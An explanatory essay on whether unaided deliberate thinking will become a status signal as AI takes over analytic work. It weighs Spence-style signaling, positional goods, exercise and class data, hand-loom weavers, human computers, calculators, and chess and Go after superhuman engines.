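# Will deliberate thinking become a status signal as AI takes over analytic work?

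## The argument and the ideas behind it

Deliberate thinking is slow, effortful reasoning that a person does without a machine supplying the answer. Schools teach it through essays and problem sets, and many office jobs pay people to do it. AI systems now write the essays, solve the problems and draft the reports. Several writers predict that most people will stop practising, that few will still reason well unaided, and that the rest will look up to those few as people now look up to the physically fit. Deliberate thinking would then be a status signal, meaning a visible trait or act that raises a person's standing with others, whether or not it earns money.

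The prediction combines several claims, and not all of its supporters accept every one. Some expect only that the ability to think deliberately will become scarce. Others expect employers to pay more for it, or strangers to admire it. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support another.

### Versions of the argument

In *Writes and Write-Nots*, the essayist and startup investor Paul Graham (2024) predicts that few people will be able to write in a couple of decades, because AI removes the pressure to learn. Writing well is hard because thinking clearly is hard, yet many jobs require writing, and more prestigious jobs tend to require more of it. People who found it difficult used to have to pay a ghostwriter, plagiarise or learn, and most learned to at least a passable standard. Now they can use AI instead. Graham expects the passable writers to disappear, leaving only good writers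 and people who cannot write at all. He thinks this matters because some kinds of thinking can only be done by writing. He compares the change to what happened to physical strength. Preindustrial work made most people strong, whereas today's strong people are "only those who choose to be", and he expects the same to become true of smart people.

Graham offers no data, and his argument depends mostly on the step from writing to thinking. If writing is one of several routes to clear thought, a world with few writers could still have plenty of thinkers. He also doesn't predict whether thinkers will be admired or better paid. The closest he comes is a bet that his readers would rather be among those who think. His comparison with strength suggests that thinking could come to be admired, since people admire fitness, but his two sentences on strength leave out much of how that admiration came about.

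In *The New Cognitive Aristocracy*, the economist Cyril Hédoin argues that people who fear the end of thinking look at the whole population, whose average can fall even as a minority improves. He expects most people gradually to lose literacy while a small group keeps or sharpens its own, possibly with AI's help, and takes the scarce intellectual jobs that remain. Literacy might even gain value as it gets rarer, because someone has to correct the machines and supply them with new material, and some readers will still care that a person did the work (a human-provenance premium, the extra that buyers pay for something they know a person made). That preference could outlast the need for people to correct the machines.

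Hédoin's minority would also have more power than gym members do. He expects it to dominate politics, the economy and culture, and he worries more about a gap in people's ability to run their own lives than about a gap in income. He calls such scenarios speculative and grants that AI may free people to work on harder problems.

Mary Harrington ties the prediction to class in *Thinking is a luxury good* (Oman Observer, 2025), though she blames the smartphone more than AI. She compares it to junk food. As ultraprocessed snacks spread, people with money and time kept a healthy diet, and obesity became linked to poverty across the developed West. She expects sustained reading and reasoning to divide by class in the same way. Her early examples are technology executives who limit their children's screen time and parents who pay $34,000 a year for a Silicon Valley primary school that restricts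 devices. In Graham's account, anyone can choose to stay smart. If Harrington is right, that choice is much easier for some families than for others, and unaided reasoning would signal a privileged upbringing at least as much as effort.

The status claim appears most openly in Snail Mail, a newsletter for founders and investors. Its writer predicts that the next status symbols will be things people deliberately do the hard way, such as cooking at home, running marathons, learning a language when machines can translate it, and reading novels rather than summaries. "The value is in the signal, not the utility," the writer concludes. The blog Farnam Street has a version that is closer to a claim about pay, in which thinking on demand tempts people to outsource their own thinking and disproportionately rewards those who refuse.

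*On Thinking*, an essay by a London School of Economics student on the forum LessWrong, uses consumer theory to explain why people who value thinking would give it up. It treats a person's own thinking and a machine's as substitutes. A rational person divides a problem between them until a little more of either brings the same benefit for its cost. When the machine gets better or cheaper, the share of thinking that the person does alone falls. Prices are falling. The AI company Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output for its new model, down from $50 for the weaker one before it, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

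The mechanism concerns the share of questions a person reasons through alone, though, and someone who uses AI to take on three times as many questions could still reason through as many alone as before. It also assumes that the person wants only the answer. Someone who reasons for pleasure or status has no reason to switch to AI when it gets cheaper. These people are the minority Graham has in mind.

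### Objections

The sharpest dissent comes from *The Thinking Class*, in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons. Its writer, who belongs to that class, argues that people who worry about the end of thinking are mourning "prestige thinking", the abstract, language-heavy reasoning that turns into reports, strategies and policy papers, and that institutions can grade. A nurse deciding what to do with a patient who does not fit the textbook also thinks, and AI reduces the value of the strategy report long before it reduces the value of the nurse's work. For most of history, very few people had the leisure or permission to do prestige thinking for a living. Mass schooling and office work let more people do it over the last couple of centuries, and the writer suggests that this was a "historical bloom", valuable and temporary.

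This is a problem for the status argument. If analysts had status because institutions paid and certified them, they may lose it when they lose the salary, however rare their skill becomes. Hybrid Horizons claims to accept about 60% of the case but resists the conclusion that thinking matters only when it pays. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that disciplined public reasoning should not be mistaken for a class marker, because democracies need it to keep a shared set of facts. That is a good reason for a society to value thinking, but it doesn't show that people will admire those who do it.

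A different objection is that people will learn to think with AI. Dan Shipper (2024), in *Writing as a Way of Thinking*, answered Graham that writing is one way to think and conversation is another, which Plato preferred, and that a well-read machine makes a good conversation partner. He points to managers, who hand most of the work to others but still have to define the problem, decide who should tackle it and judge what comes back, and who often change their minds. Shipper has a commercial interest in this view, since his company sells AI writing tools. Also, most managers did the work for years before they supervised it. Their example shows that people who already know how to do the work can delegate it and still think, but it is little evidence about people who delegate from the start.

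The economist Johan Fourie, in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, splits writing into seven tasks, including transcription, generating candidate arguments, criticism, and practice for later ability. Suppose a researcher has forty hours to settle a paper's argument. If each version takes seven hours to draft and one to check against the evidence, she can examine five. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, she can examine twenty, and the best of twenty will usually beat the best of five. But if AI also makes the first attempt to put the problem into words, she loses the practice that builds judgement. Her paper improves this year and her unaided ability declines. Fourie therefore predicts that people will differ less in what they produce with AI and may differ more in what they can do without it. He recommends writing one's own account first and using AI afterwards.

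That prediction is compatible with both Graham's and Shipper's views, and it implies that the outcome depends on habits. Fourie acknowledges that the evidence is uneven. Experiments on skill loss among AI users are directly relevant to the prediction.

### How much analytic work AI does

Every version of the argument assumes that AI takes over a large part of analytic work, meaning tasks that call for reasoning, problem solving or judgement that nobody can reduce to fixed rules. One broad measure of this is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which contains 240 freelance projects, most of them from people who work through Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave AI agents the same briefs and files, and human evaluators judged whether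 a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later round in which Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The models in that round were better equipped than the 2025 agents, with up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional applications, and a second agent to criticise each draft. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) covered the 9 November 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%. Anthropic reports 21.3% for its own Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

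These figures only partly measure analytic work, since many of the projects are in design, computer-aided drafting, video and audio. Mazeika and colleagues chose this mix because agents already did relatively well at software, research and writing, so the index probably understates what AI can do with an essay or a market analysis. But it overstates what AI can do in whole jobs, because the researchers left out projects that required dealing with other people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that tasks this self-contained cannot show that AI has automated a profession. In the Center for AI Safety's data, the success rate did not fall as projects took humans longer, so a person who hands over forty hours' worth of work has not shown that they spent forty hours on it.

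### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that shows a hidden quality because it is easier for people who have the quality than for those who lack it. The standard model comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer can learn about an applicant's ability before hiring. Education can signal ability only if it is easier for more able applicants to acquire. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants facing the same wage offer would acquire the same amount, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

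Spence's example has two groups, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some threshold amount *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. For any threshold between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the first group more than the extra pay of 1 and the second group less, so only the second group gets the education. This confirms the employer's belief that people who reach the threshold are more productive. Education doesn't raise productivity in this example, so a higher threshold within that range wastes more effort without sorting people any better.

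The same logic applies to an essay. Suppose an employer pays 100 to applicants it thinks are able and 60 to the others. Writing an essay without AI costs an able applicant 20 in time and effort, and anyone else 50. AI then cuts the cost to 2 for everyone.

| Situation | Pay with essay | Cost of essay | Left over | Pay without essay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, able applicant | 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 | Writes |
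| Unaided, other applicant | 100 | 50 | 50 | 60 | Does not write |
| With AI, at first, everyone | 100 | 2 | 98 | 60 | Sends one |
| With AI, once employers adjust, everyone | 80 | 2 | 78 | 60 | Sends one |

The 80 in the last row is the average of 100 and 60. Employers can offer no more than that when half the applicants are able and all of them have sent an essay. No applicant gains by leaving the essay out, as long as employers treat a missing essay as a bad sign and pay 60. Spence also described this outcome, in which a job has a stable requirement that conveys no information and serves no function.

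The able applicant ends up with 78 instead of 80, and the other applicant gains 18. The employer still pays an average wage of 80 but no longer knows which kind of applicant it has hired. The able lose little here because they are half the population. If they were one applicant in ten, average pay would settle at 64, leaving them 62 after the cost of the essay, a loss of 18. Able applicants lose more from the signal's failure when they are scarcer, so they have more reason to find another.

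With 40 at stake, any replacement has to cost the able less than 40 and everyone else more than 40. The likeliest candidates are tasks done while somebody watches, such as a supervised exam, an oral defence with follow-up questions, or a problem worked at a whiteboard. Say an oral exam costs the able 25 and the others 55. It sorts applicants again and leaves the able with 75. When the able are half the population, they have no reason to want the exam, because they get 78 from the essay even though it no longer sorts anyone. When they are one in ten, the essay leaves them with only 62, so they are better off with the exam. If Graham is right that unaided thinkers will become rare, demand for tests of this kind should grow.

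Watched tests are an imperfect signal of deliberate thinking because they reward quickness and composure, while deliberate thinking is slow and mostly silent. The Agora Collective's *What Happens When Intelligence Becomes Cheap?* lists the outward signs institutions used to trust as evidence of thought: the essay, the interview, the personal statement and the presentation. AI can now produce the written ones outright, and the spoken ones favour good talkers. A columnist in the student newspaper Pipe Dream complains of "performative intellectualism", such as seminar answers that aim to sound fluent or captions that quote someone obscure. Such displays are easier for a glib student than for a thoughtful one, but the model requires them to be easier for the thoughtful one.

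Essays written without AI were also an imperfect signal of ability. Fourie describes a researcher with good evidence who needs three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker writes in one. The extra time has nothing to do with her ability, and AI removes this distortion. He expects polished prose to become a less reliable sign of quality overall, but a more reliable one for writers like her.

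Spence noted in passing that education may signal things other than work potential, such as status. His argument also applies when an audience replaces the employer and social standing replaces pay, with one difference. An employer who misjudges people loses money and eventually notices, whereas onlookers lose very little, so they could go on admiring a faked display of thought for a long time.

### Positional goods and Veblen goods

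A positional good is something valued because others do not have it. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976 without defining it, and Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that he meant something wider. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply cannot be expanded much without spoiling them, such as old master paintings, unspoilt landscapes and leadership jobs. Status symbols are the positional goods that people enjoy for the scarcity itself. Hirsch also observed that when more people compete for the same few good jobs, employers screen harder and everyone spends longer on qualifications, but the number of good jobs does not grow. The move from essay to oral exam would be another round of this competition.

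A Veblen good, named after the economist Thorstein Veblen, is one that people want more when its price rises, because they want to display the price. Leibenstein (1950), in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand*, brought this effect into economic theory along with the snob effect, in which people want a thing less as others take it up. Harrington's $34,000 school could be a Veblen good. Deliberate thinking fits less neatly, because it takes time and effort rather than money, and because most of its value doesn't depend on how few people can do it. A person who can follow a mortgage contract benefits just as much if the neighbours can too. If everyone could, that person would lose only the standing that comes from having a rare skill.

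### Rarity, pay and admiration

Rarity, pay and admiration can each change without the others. In the essay example, an able applicant's pay falls from 100 to 80 even though half the applicants are able throughout. A skill can also become rare without paying more. Few people can still take shorthand, but hardly any employer wants them to, because recording machines removed the demand along with the practitioners. Farnam Street forecasts higher rewards for independent thinkers because their supply is shrinking, but leaves out the shrinking demand for them. Hédoin is more careful and expects literacy to gain value only insofar as somebody still needs it. People can also admire an activity that earns nothing. Amateur marathon runners are admired even though they pay to enter the race. Eighteenth-century moralists treated novel-reading as an idle vice, and Snail Mail now treats it as a mark of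 depth, though it was unpaid all along.

For deliberate thinking to become a status signal, it must be rare, visible, hard to fake and still admired. It is not yet clear that it will be rare, because most people would have to lose the ability or never acquire it, and people who use AI often may still be able to think without it. Thinking is also harder to see than muscle, because it shows mainly through its products, which machines can now make too. An act is hard to fake when it meets Spence's requirement of being clearly easier for able people than for others, and it must do so even when everyone has AI.

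Of the conditions, Hybrid Horizons gives most reason to doubt the last, that people still admire the ability once they no longer need it. That condition may also conflict with the first. Anyone can see someone lift a barbell, but telling a sound argument from a merely fluent one takes some of the same skill as making a sound one. If Graham and Hédoin are right that few people will keep that skill, few may be able to recognize it in others.

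## Physical strength and handcraft after mechanisation

Graham compares thinking with strength only briefly, but the comparison can be checked against history. Machines took over most heavy labour and most handcraft generations ago, and the record shows who kept those skills, whether employers went on paying for them, and whether other people came to admire them. Strength fits the prediction fairly well, but hand weavers fared much worse.

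### Heavy work and the standing of strength

About 90% of the American labour force farmed in 1790. Agriculture employed 41% in 1900 and under 1% in 2024, according to *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* (2026), a preprint on what physical decline may suggest about AI's effect on the mind. Growing 100 bushels of wheat took roughly 370 hours of labour in 1800 and about 7 in the early 1980s. Factory jobs declined later. In *Trends over 5 Decades in U.S. Occupation-Related Physical Activity*, Church, Thomas and colleagues (2011) rated the physical intensity of each private industry and counted its jobs. Industries that required at least moderate activity had 48% of jobs in 1960 and 20% in 2008. The researchers estimated that men burned about 140 fewer calories in an average working day in 2008 than in 1960, and women 124 fewer. The true drop is probably larger, because they gave each industry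 a single rating for all five decades even though new machinery made factory work lighter.

Americans did not make up the difference in their free time. Church and colleagues note that the share who met the federal exercise recommendation had stayed about the same for decades. Norwegians may have done better. *Time trends in physical activity in the Tromsø study*, which uses a long-running survey of one Norwegian city, reports that the share of sedentary jobs rose from 35% in 1979–80 to 57% in 2015–16, while the share of people exercising almost every day rose from 19% to 28% in the last eight years of that period.

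Allen (2017) found in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that the real earnings of building labourers in Lancashire rose steadily between 1770 and 1860, while those of farm labourers barely changed. Both jobs took strength, so strength alone cannot explain the difference. Pay also depended on whether employers wanted the work done and had a machine to do it.

Thorstein Veblen described how strength could lose its status and then regain it. In 1899 he argued that the rich won respect by showing that they did not have to work. Spotless linen, a top hat and a walking stick showed that the wearer could not be doing anything useful. Where upper-class men valued women for their labour, he wrote, they admired a robust, large-limbed woman. Once a high-ranking wife was expected to be idle, they admired small hands and a slender waist. He thought this taste was reversing in his own day, because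 so many families could afford an idle wife that idleness no longer marked high rank. If he was right, strength regained its appeal once weakness became common, and Graham's readers would have to expect the same of thinking.

Veblen explained sport in a similar way. Respectable people could not be seen doing useful labour, but pointless exertion bored them. Sport gave them a goal without producing anything useful. If he was right, people admire athletic strength partly because the athlete doesn't need it to earn a living. That is a problem for anyone who expects unaided thinking to become both better paid and more admired. But Veblen had no data, and he quickly dismissed other reasons people gave for playing sport, such as recreation.

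### Who exercises now

In 2024, 47.2% of US adults met the federal aerobic guideline of at least 150 minutes of moderate activity or 75 minutes of vigorous activity a week, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Aerobic Physical Activity Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (2026). The figure comes from a national survey that asks adults how much they exercise in their leisure time. Haile and Zablotsky used the survey's 2022 round to count adults who met the aerobic guideline and also did muscle-strengthening exercise on at least two days a week.

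| Education | Aerobic guideline, 2024 | Aerobic and strength guidelines, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 32.3% | 12.2% (this row and the next combined) |
| High-school diploma | 38.6% | |
| Some college | 47.4% | – |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 58.5% | 33.6% |
| All adults | 47.2% | 22.5% |

The pattern is similar for income. Adults in families below twice the poverty line were the least likely to meet the aerobic guideline, and above that level the share who met it rose with income.

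These figures fit the idea that a skill becomes a class marker once work no longer requires it. Graduates in that survey were nearly three times as likely as the least educated group to meet the standard that includes strength training, the exercise closest to the old heavy work, but less than twice as likely to meet the aerobic guideline alone. Graham says the strong are now those who choose to be. The survey suggests that this choice is easier for people with more schooling and money, as Harrington expects for sustained reading.

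But the survey counts only leisure-time activity, so a roofer who carries tiles all day and rests in the evening does not meet the guideline. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who does manual work. Illness can also reduce both exercise and earnings. Among adults in excellent or very good health, 57.8% met the aerobic guideline, compared with 23.7% of those in fair or poor health. Figures from one year also cannot show that the gap opened because heavy jobs disappeared.

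Exercise is also a poor guide to any one person's class. Two-thirds of graduates do not meet both guidelines, while about one in eight of the least educated adults do. The pattern also doesn't support Graham's prediction that the middle will vanish. Nearly half of American adults still exercise enough to meet a demanding guideline, and the share rises with each level of education.

### The suntan

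People often cite the suntan as a trait whose meaning changed. In the eighteenth century tanned skin suggested a farm worker or labourer, and after the 1920s it suggested someone with time for tennis and the beach. JSTOR Daily's *The Meaning of Tanning* attributes this account to the scholars Phillip Vannini and Aaron McCright. The historian Catherine Cocks disputes it in *Getting a Little Color*, arguing that tanning began as a matter of race more than class, with white Americans playing at being nonwhite to seem youthful and close to nature. Her evidence includes a Chicago newspaper's complaint about tanned holidaymakers in August 1907, well before the 1920s.

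Cocks is persuasive about the origins, but a tan did come to stand for leisure and travel later in the century, as Creed (2022) describes in *From ‘Immoral’ Users to ‘Sunbed Addicts’*. Creed studies what happened next in Britain, where sunbeds arrived in 1978 as an expensive luxury for affluent, fitness-conscious people. Manufacturers then began mass-producing cheap ones, and by the late 1980s newspapers and television were portraying sunbed users as vain, immoral and working class.

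Medical evidence linking sunbeds to skin cancer appeared at about the same time, so falling prices were not the only cause. Yet tans stayed fashionable. A 1989 survey found that the public already knew about the cancer risk but kept tanning, and the *Daily Mail* both campaigned against sunbeds and recommended sessions to its readers. The contempt was mostly for people who got their tans cheaply. People who pass off AI's reasoning as their own may face the same contempt if others can tell.

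### Hand-loom weavers

In the 1780s spinning mills flooded Britain with cheap cotton yarn, and manufacturers needed far more weavers to turn it into cloth. Allen calculates that from 1793 to 1817, before factories took up the power loom, hand-loom weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have if the pay pattern of the 1770s had continued.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers in Britain | Share of cotton cloth from power looms |
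|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% |

Hand weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, while most of them were still at work, and employment followed in the 1830s and 1840s. They were exposed because they worked by the piece and earned whatever remained of the price of the cloth after the yarn and the manufacturer's costs. Allen puts the price of a standard piece of printing cloth at 300 pence in the good years. At the old rates of pay it would have sold for 245 pence, so a price only 18% lower went with earnings about half as high. Power looms could ruin hand weavers by lowering the price of cloth, even while hand weavers still made much of it. Power looms probably do not explain the whole decline, since earnings had begun to fall soon after 1815, when the looms made very little cloth.

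Hand weavers' pay did not recover as they became rarer. By the middle of the century their numbers had fallen by more than four-fifths from their peak, yet building labourers earned three to four times as much as they did.

Hand weavers' high pay may even have brought the power loom sooner. The first commercially successful one, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It was still profitable because factories ran it for longer hours, the women who operated it earned less, and hand weavers' high earnings made their cloth expensive. Allen estimates that without those high earnings the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed engineers did not reach for almost another twenty years.

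Ulster's linen industry supports him. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, but in the 1840s Irish weavers earned so little that manufacturers kept them on hand looms. After the Famine reduced the workforce and wages rose, power weaving spread. This weakens the case that employers will pay more and more for the few remaining unaided thinkers, because the more a scarce skill costs, the more a company can earn by automating it.

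### Handmade goods as a luxury

Handwork eventually gained prestige. Allen remarks that hand looms ended up as "play things for the artsy-craftsy middle class". In 1899 Veblen described an established taste for handmade goods among the well-to-do, which he thought depended on machines. Once factories made smoother and cheaper things than any craftsman could, small irregularities became proof of expensive labour. Similarly, candles were not considered elegant when they were the cheapest light available, but after gas and electric light arrived, people with money preferred them at dinner.

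He also argued that the appeal of handmade goods lay largely in their cost. He guessed that if a hand-wrought silver spoon turned out to be a clever imitation, its owner would lose 80 or 90% or more of their satisfaction with it, even though only a trained eye could tell the difference. If so, buyers will pay more for human work only while they can trust the label.

The prestige came too late to help the weavers of 1825, since Veblen described this taste 74 years later. It could not have supported many of them anyway, because the market depended on scarcity. One of Veblen's examples is the Kelmscott Press, where William Morris printed books by old methods, and he notes that the finest books of this kind came out in limited editions because buyers wanted them scarce. Such a market can employ a few printers or weavers, but not 240,000. Similarly, a few writers might sell essays and analysis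 that readers prize because a person reasoned them out, while most people who once did such work for a salary would have to find other jobs.

### Where thinking may differ from strength

Fitness is easier to see than reasoning, and exercise improves health whatever employers or onlookers think of it. It lowers blood pressure and the risk of chronic disease, and *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* attributes about 5.3 million deaths a year to inactivity. Governments promote exercise for this reason. Hand weaving had no comparable benefit for the weaver, and it nearly disappeared when it stopped paying.

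Thinking also benefits the thinker. It helps people run their own lives and notice when someone is misleading them, and many people enjoy it. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* argues that weak reasoning, unlike a weak bicep, impairs the judgement a person needs to notice the problem. That makes reasoning more important to keep than strength, and its loss easier to miss.

However, a machine cannot exercise for anyone, whereas AI can supply many of the answers people used to work out themselves. Someone who wants to know which of two loans is cheaper can get nearly all the benefit of working it out by asking AI. People cannot so easily hand over deciding what they want or whether to trust the answer. If the benefits of thinking through those decisions are large and people act on them, many will go on thinking and the ability will not be rare. Exercise suggests that people often don't act on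 such benefits. Its benefits are large and well publicised, yet about half of American adults fall short of the guideline.

Schools could also keep good reasoning common. *What Will We Be as We Atrophy?* (Aflatooni, 2026), a policy paper that makes the same comparison with the body, recommends lessons without AI, extended reading away from devices, and oral exams. These would do for reasoning roughly what physical education does for fitness. If they worked, more people would reason well, so reasoning well would bring less status.

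### The four conditions

Of the four conditions, exercise meets rarity least well. Regular strength training is less common than aerobic exercise, but more than a fifth of adults do both. Hand weaving did become rare, but it also stopped paying. Deliberate thinking would have to decline much further than exercise has before it marked out a small elite.

Fitness is visible and hard to fake in person, but easy to overstate in words. In older American data that Church and colleagues cite, about one adult in four reported meeting the exercise recommendation, but only one in twenty met it when researchers measured activity with motion sensors. Most claims to have thought something through are also made in words, and a polished essay no longer supports them.

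Sport helped physical strength stay admired after mechanisation, because spectators can see who is stronger without being strong themselves. Buyers admired handmade goods as proof of expensive labour. Unaided reasoning has few contests that an untrained audience can follow, and chess is the best known.

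## Arithmetic, chess and mathematics after machines surpassed people

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet people still admire grandmasters for their play. Machines had already replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, and few now remember that the job existed. A phone now does arithmetic and plays chess better than anyone, so the machine's superiority cannot explain why chess skill kept its standing and arithmetic skill did not. The difference matters for research mathematics, where AI solved several famous open problems in 2026 and mathematicians are arguing over what should now earn them credit.

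### Arithmetic as a job

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the word "computer" usually meant a person who calculated for pay. Employers divided the work so finely that most computers needed little mathematics. When the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced new logarithm tables in the 1790s, a few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into step-by-step instructions, and several dozen computers added and subtracted. The Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government opened in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed, divided its work in a similar way and had about 450 computers at its peak.

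Arithmetic work paid poorly, even for people of great ability. Harvard's observatory paid Henrietta Leavitt 30 cents an hour when she found the relation that let astronomers measure distances to other galaxies. The prestige went to the people who decided what to calculate, so paid arithmetic had little prestige to lose when machines arrived.

A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out the path of an artillery shell. The ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946, took about 30 seconds. The army chose its first six programmers from among its human computers. Some people still trusted hand calculation for a while. Before his orbital flight in 1962, the astronaut John Glenn asked Katherine Johnson, who had joined NASA's forerunner as a human computer, to check the machine's figures by hand. Johnson became famous in her nineties, after a presidential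 medal in 2015 and the film *Hidden Figures* in 2016. Her admirers honoured what she had achieved under segregation, but employers did not go back to hiring people to do sums. Like hand-loom weavers, human computers became rare, but their pay did not rise as a result.

### Calculators and pupils' skills

Most people never calculated for a living, and schools kept teaching arithmetic after that job disappeared. When pocket calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that pupils would stop learning arithmetic. Researchers have tested many times whether this happens.

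In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies, most of which compared classes that used calculators alongside ordinary lessons with classes that had only the lessons. Pupils of average ability who had used calculators generally did better on pencil-and-paper tests afterwards. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. In a 2003 analysis of 54 later studies, Aimee Ellington found clear gains when pupils could also use a calculator in the test. When they could not, the results were mixed, but calculators did no harm overall.

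These studies provide limited evidence about the effects of AI. The pupils used calculators while still learning arithmetic by hand, and many of the trials lasted only weeks. None measured what happens to adults who have not done long division since leaving school. Pupils with calculators also still have to decide what to add or divide, which is much of the reasoning in a word problem, whereas an AI system can solve the whole problem.

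In England, the Calculator-Aware Number project of the late 1980s gave primary pupils free use of calculators, stopped teaching the standard written methods and put more effort into mental calculation. Kenneth Ruthven later compared older pupils from participating schools with pupils from similar schools nearby. Those from the project schools were more willing to calculate in their heads and used more efficient methods when they did. His study covered only a handful of schools, but it suggests that pupils can still develop a skill that machines perform if teachers make that skill a focus of their lessons.

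Arithmetic skill can also decline for reasons that have little to do with machines. In Dutch national tests, 12-year-olds became less accurate at multi-digit division between 1997 and 2004. Marian Hickendorff and colleagues traced part of the decline to pupils who no longer wrote down their working, after a reform had made the traditional written method less central. In both countries the outcome depended heavily on what schools asked children to practise.

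### What fast mental arithmetic is worth

Exceptional speed at arithmetic has long drawn audiences. In 1812 Zerah Colburn, an eight-year-old from Vermont, did sums for paying spectators in London. Shakuntala Devi multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds at Imperial College London in 1980, when calculators were already common. Since 2004 a few dozen specialists have met every two years or so for a Mental Calculation World Cup. Their skill is rare, easy to see on a stage and hard to fake. People admire it, but mostly as a curiosity, and the best mental calculators are far less famous than the best chess players.

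Ordinary quickness with numbers brings even less status. Someone who splits a restaurant bill in her head may get a moment's approval, but the others want the total and each has a phone. Of the four conditions (rare, visible, hard to fake and still admired), everyday arithmetic most clearly fails the last, because customers bought arithmetic for the answer, which is the same whoever produces it.

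Some employers still reward mental arithmetic. Trading firms such as Optiver give applicants a test of 80 sums in eight minutes, although computers do the firms' arithmetic. The firms presumably want evidence of concentration and quickness under pressure, which the test makes hard to fake as long as applicants can't use a calculator. Employers might likewise go on testing unaided reasoning after they stop needing it.

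### Chess since Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. The win led to many headlines about whether computers could now outthink people (Scientific American, *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*). Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer that the public could not use. A phone program now plays far stronger chess, as the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster notes in comparing chess with mathematics (Buckmaster (2026), *Mathematics is a subject for the young*).

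Chess has grown since then. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, though many of them are idle. The pandemic and the Netflix drama *The Queen's Gambit* drove much of the growth. The number of rated tournament players has also grown enormously, partly because FIDE, the international federation, lowered the minimum rating from 2000 in the mid-1990s to 1000 by 2012. Nobody can say how popular chess would have been without chess programs, but people did not stop playing once machines had mastered the game.

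Chess has kept its admirers, but it has done much less to raise top players' pay. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in the 1990 world championship, about $7 million in 2024 prices. Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024. Newer online events add to what the elite can win, and grandmasters such as Hikaru Nakamura stream their games to tens of thousands of live viewers, but at most a few dozen players live well from prizes.

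The best players have also become stronger. Fewer than a dozen players had ratings of 2700 or more in 1997, against more than thirty in the early 2020s. FIDE bases ratings on results, so higher ratings could mean only that the scale has drifted. In 2011, Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used engines to grade the moves themselves and found that a given rating had meant much the same quality of play over the decades. With engines, a talented teenager in Chennai no longer needs a Soviet-trained coach to learn why a move is bad. Buckmaster credits engines with opening high-level preparation to people everywhere, which produced the most globally diverse generation of top players so far.

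### Why using an engine is cheating

Grandmasters prepare with engines every day, but FIDE forbids any outside advice during a game. A player caught with a phone in the playing area normally loses at once. One or two hints at critical moments would be enough to decide a game between strong players, and the result would not show which of them plays better. Organisers of top events search players and delay broadcasts so that accomplices cannot send moves in time. In 2019 a 58-year-old grandmaster, whose rating had climbed suspiciously close to 2700, was caught using a phone in a toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE took away his title and banned him for six years.

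Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, instead allows engines because its international federation could never police them. Almost every top-level game now ends in a draw, and very few people follow the competitions. Correspondence chess never had a large audience, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows what chess looks like when nobody can be sure whether a player or an engine found the moves.

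All of this makes chess skill hard to fake. The ratings make it visible, and broadcasts show an engine's running estimate of who is winning, which helps even weak players follow an elite game and appreciate the grandmasters. This partly answers the worry that a population that has stopped reasoning will be unable to recognise good reasoning in others. But a chess engine can grade every move because the game has a definite aim. Arguments about housing policy or a patient's treatment can't be scored this way, so most people would be relying on the AI's opinion about which side reasoned well.

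So chess meets all four conditions. But it also met them before 1997, and by then its institutions had spent a century organising contests between named people. After Deep Blue, they had to defend those contests, which was easier than inventing them would have been.

### Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Lee retired in 2019, saying that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat. Most other professionals kept playing and got better.

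*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyzes 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It uses a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's preferred move. The smaller the gap, the better the decision. Decision quality changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman AI arrived. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before, and those novel moves became more closely linked with good decisions.

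Memorising the program's moves might explain some of the improvement, but the remaining moves still improved sharply when the researchers removed every human move that matched the program's best choice. They leave open whether novelty caused the improvement or whether players improved for some other reason and tried new things along the way.

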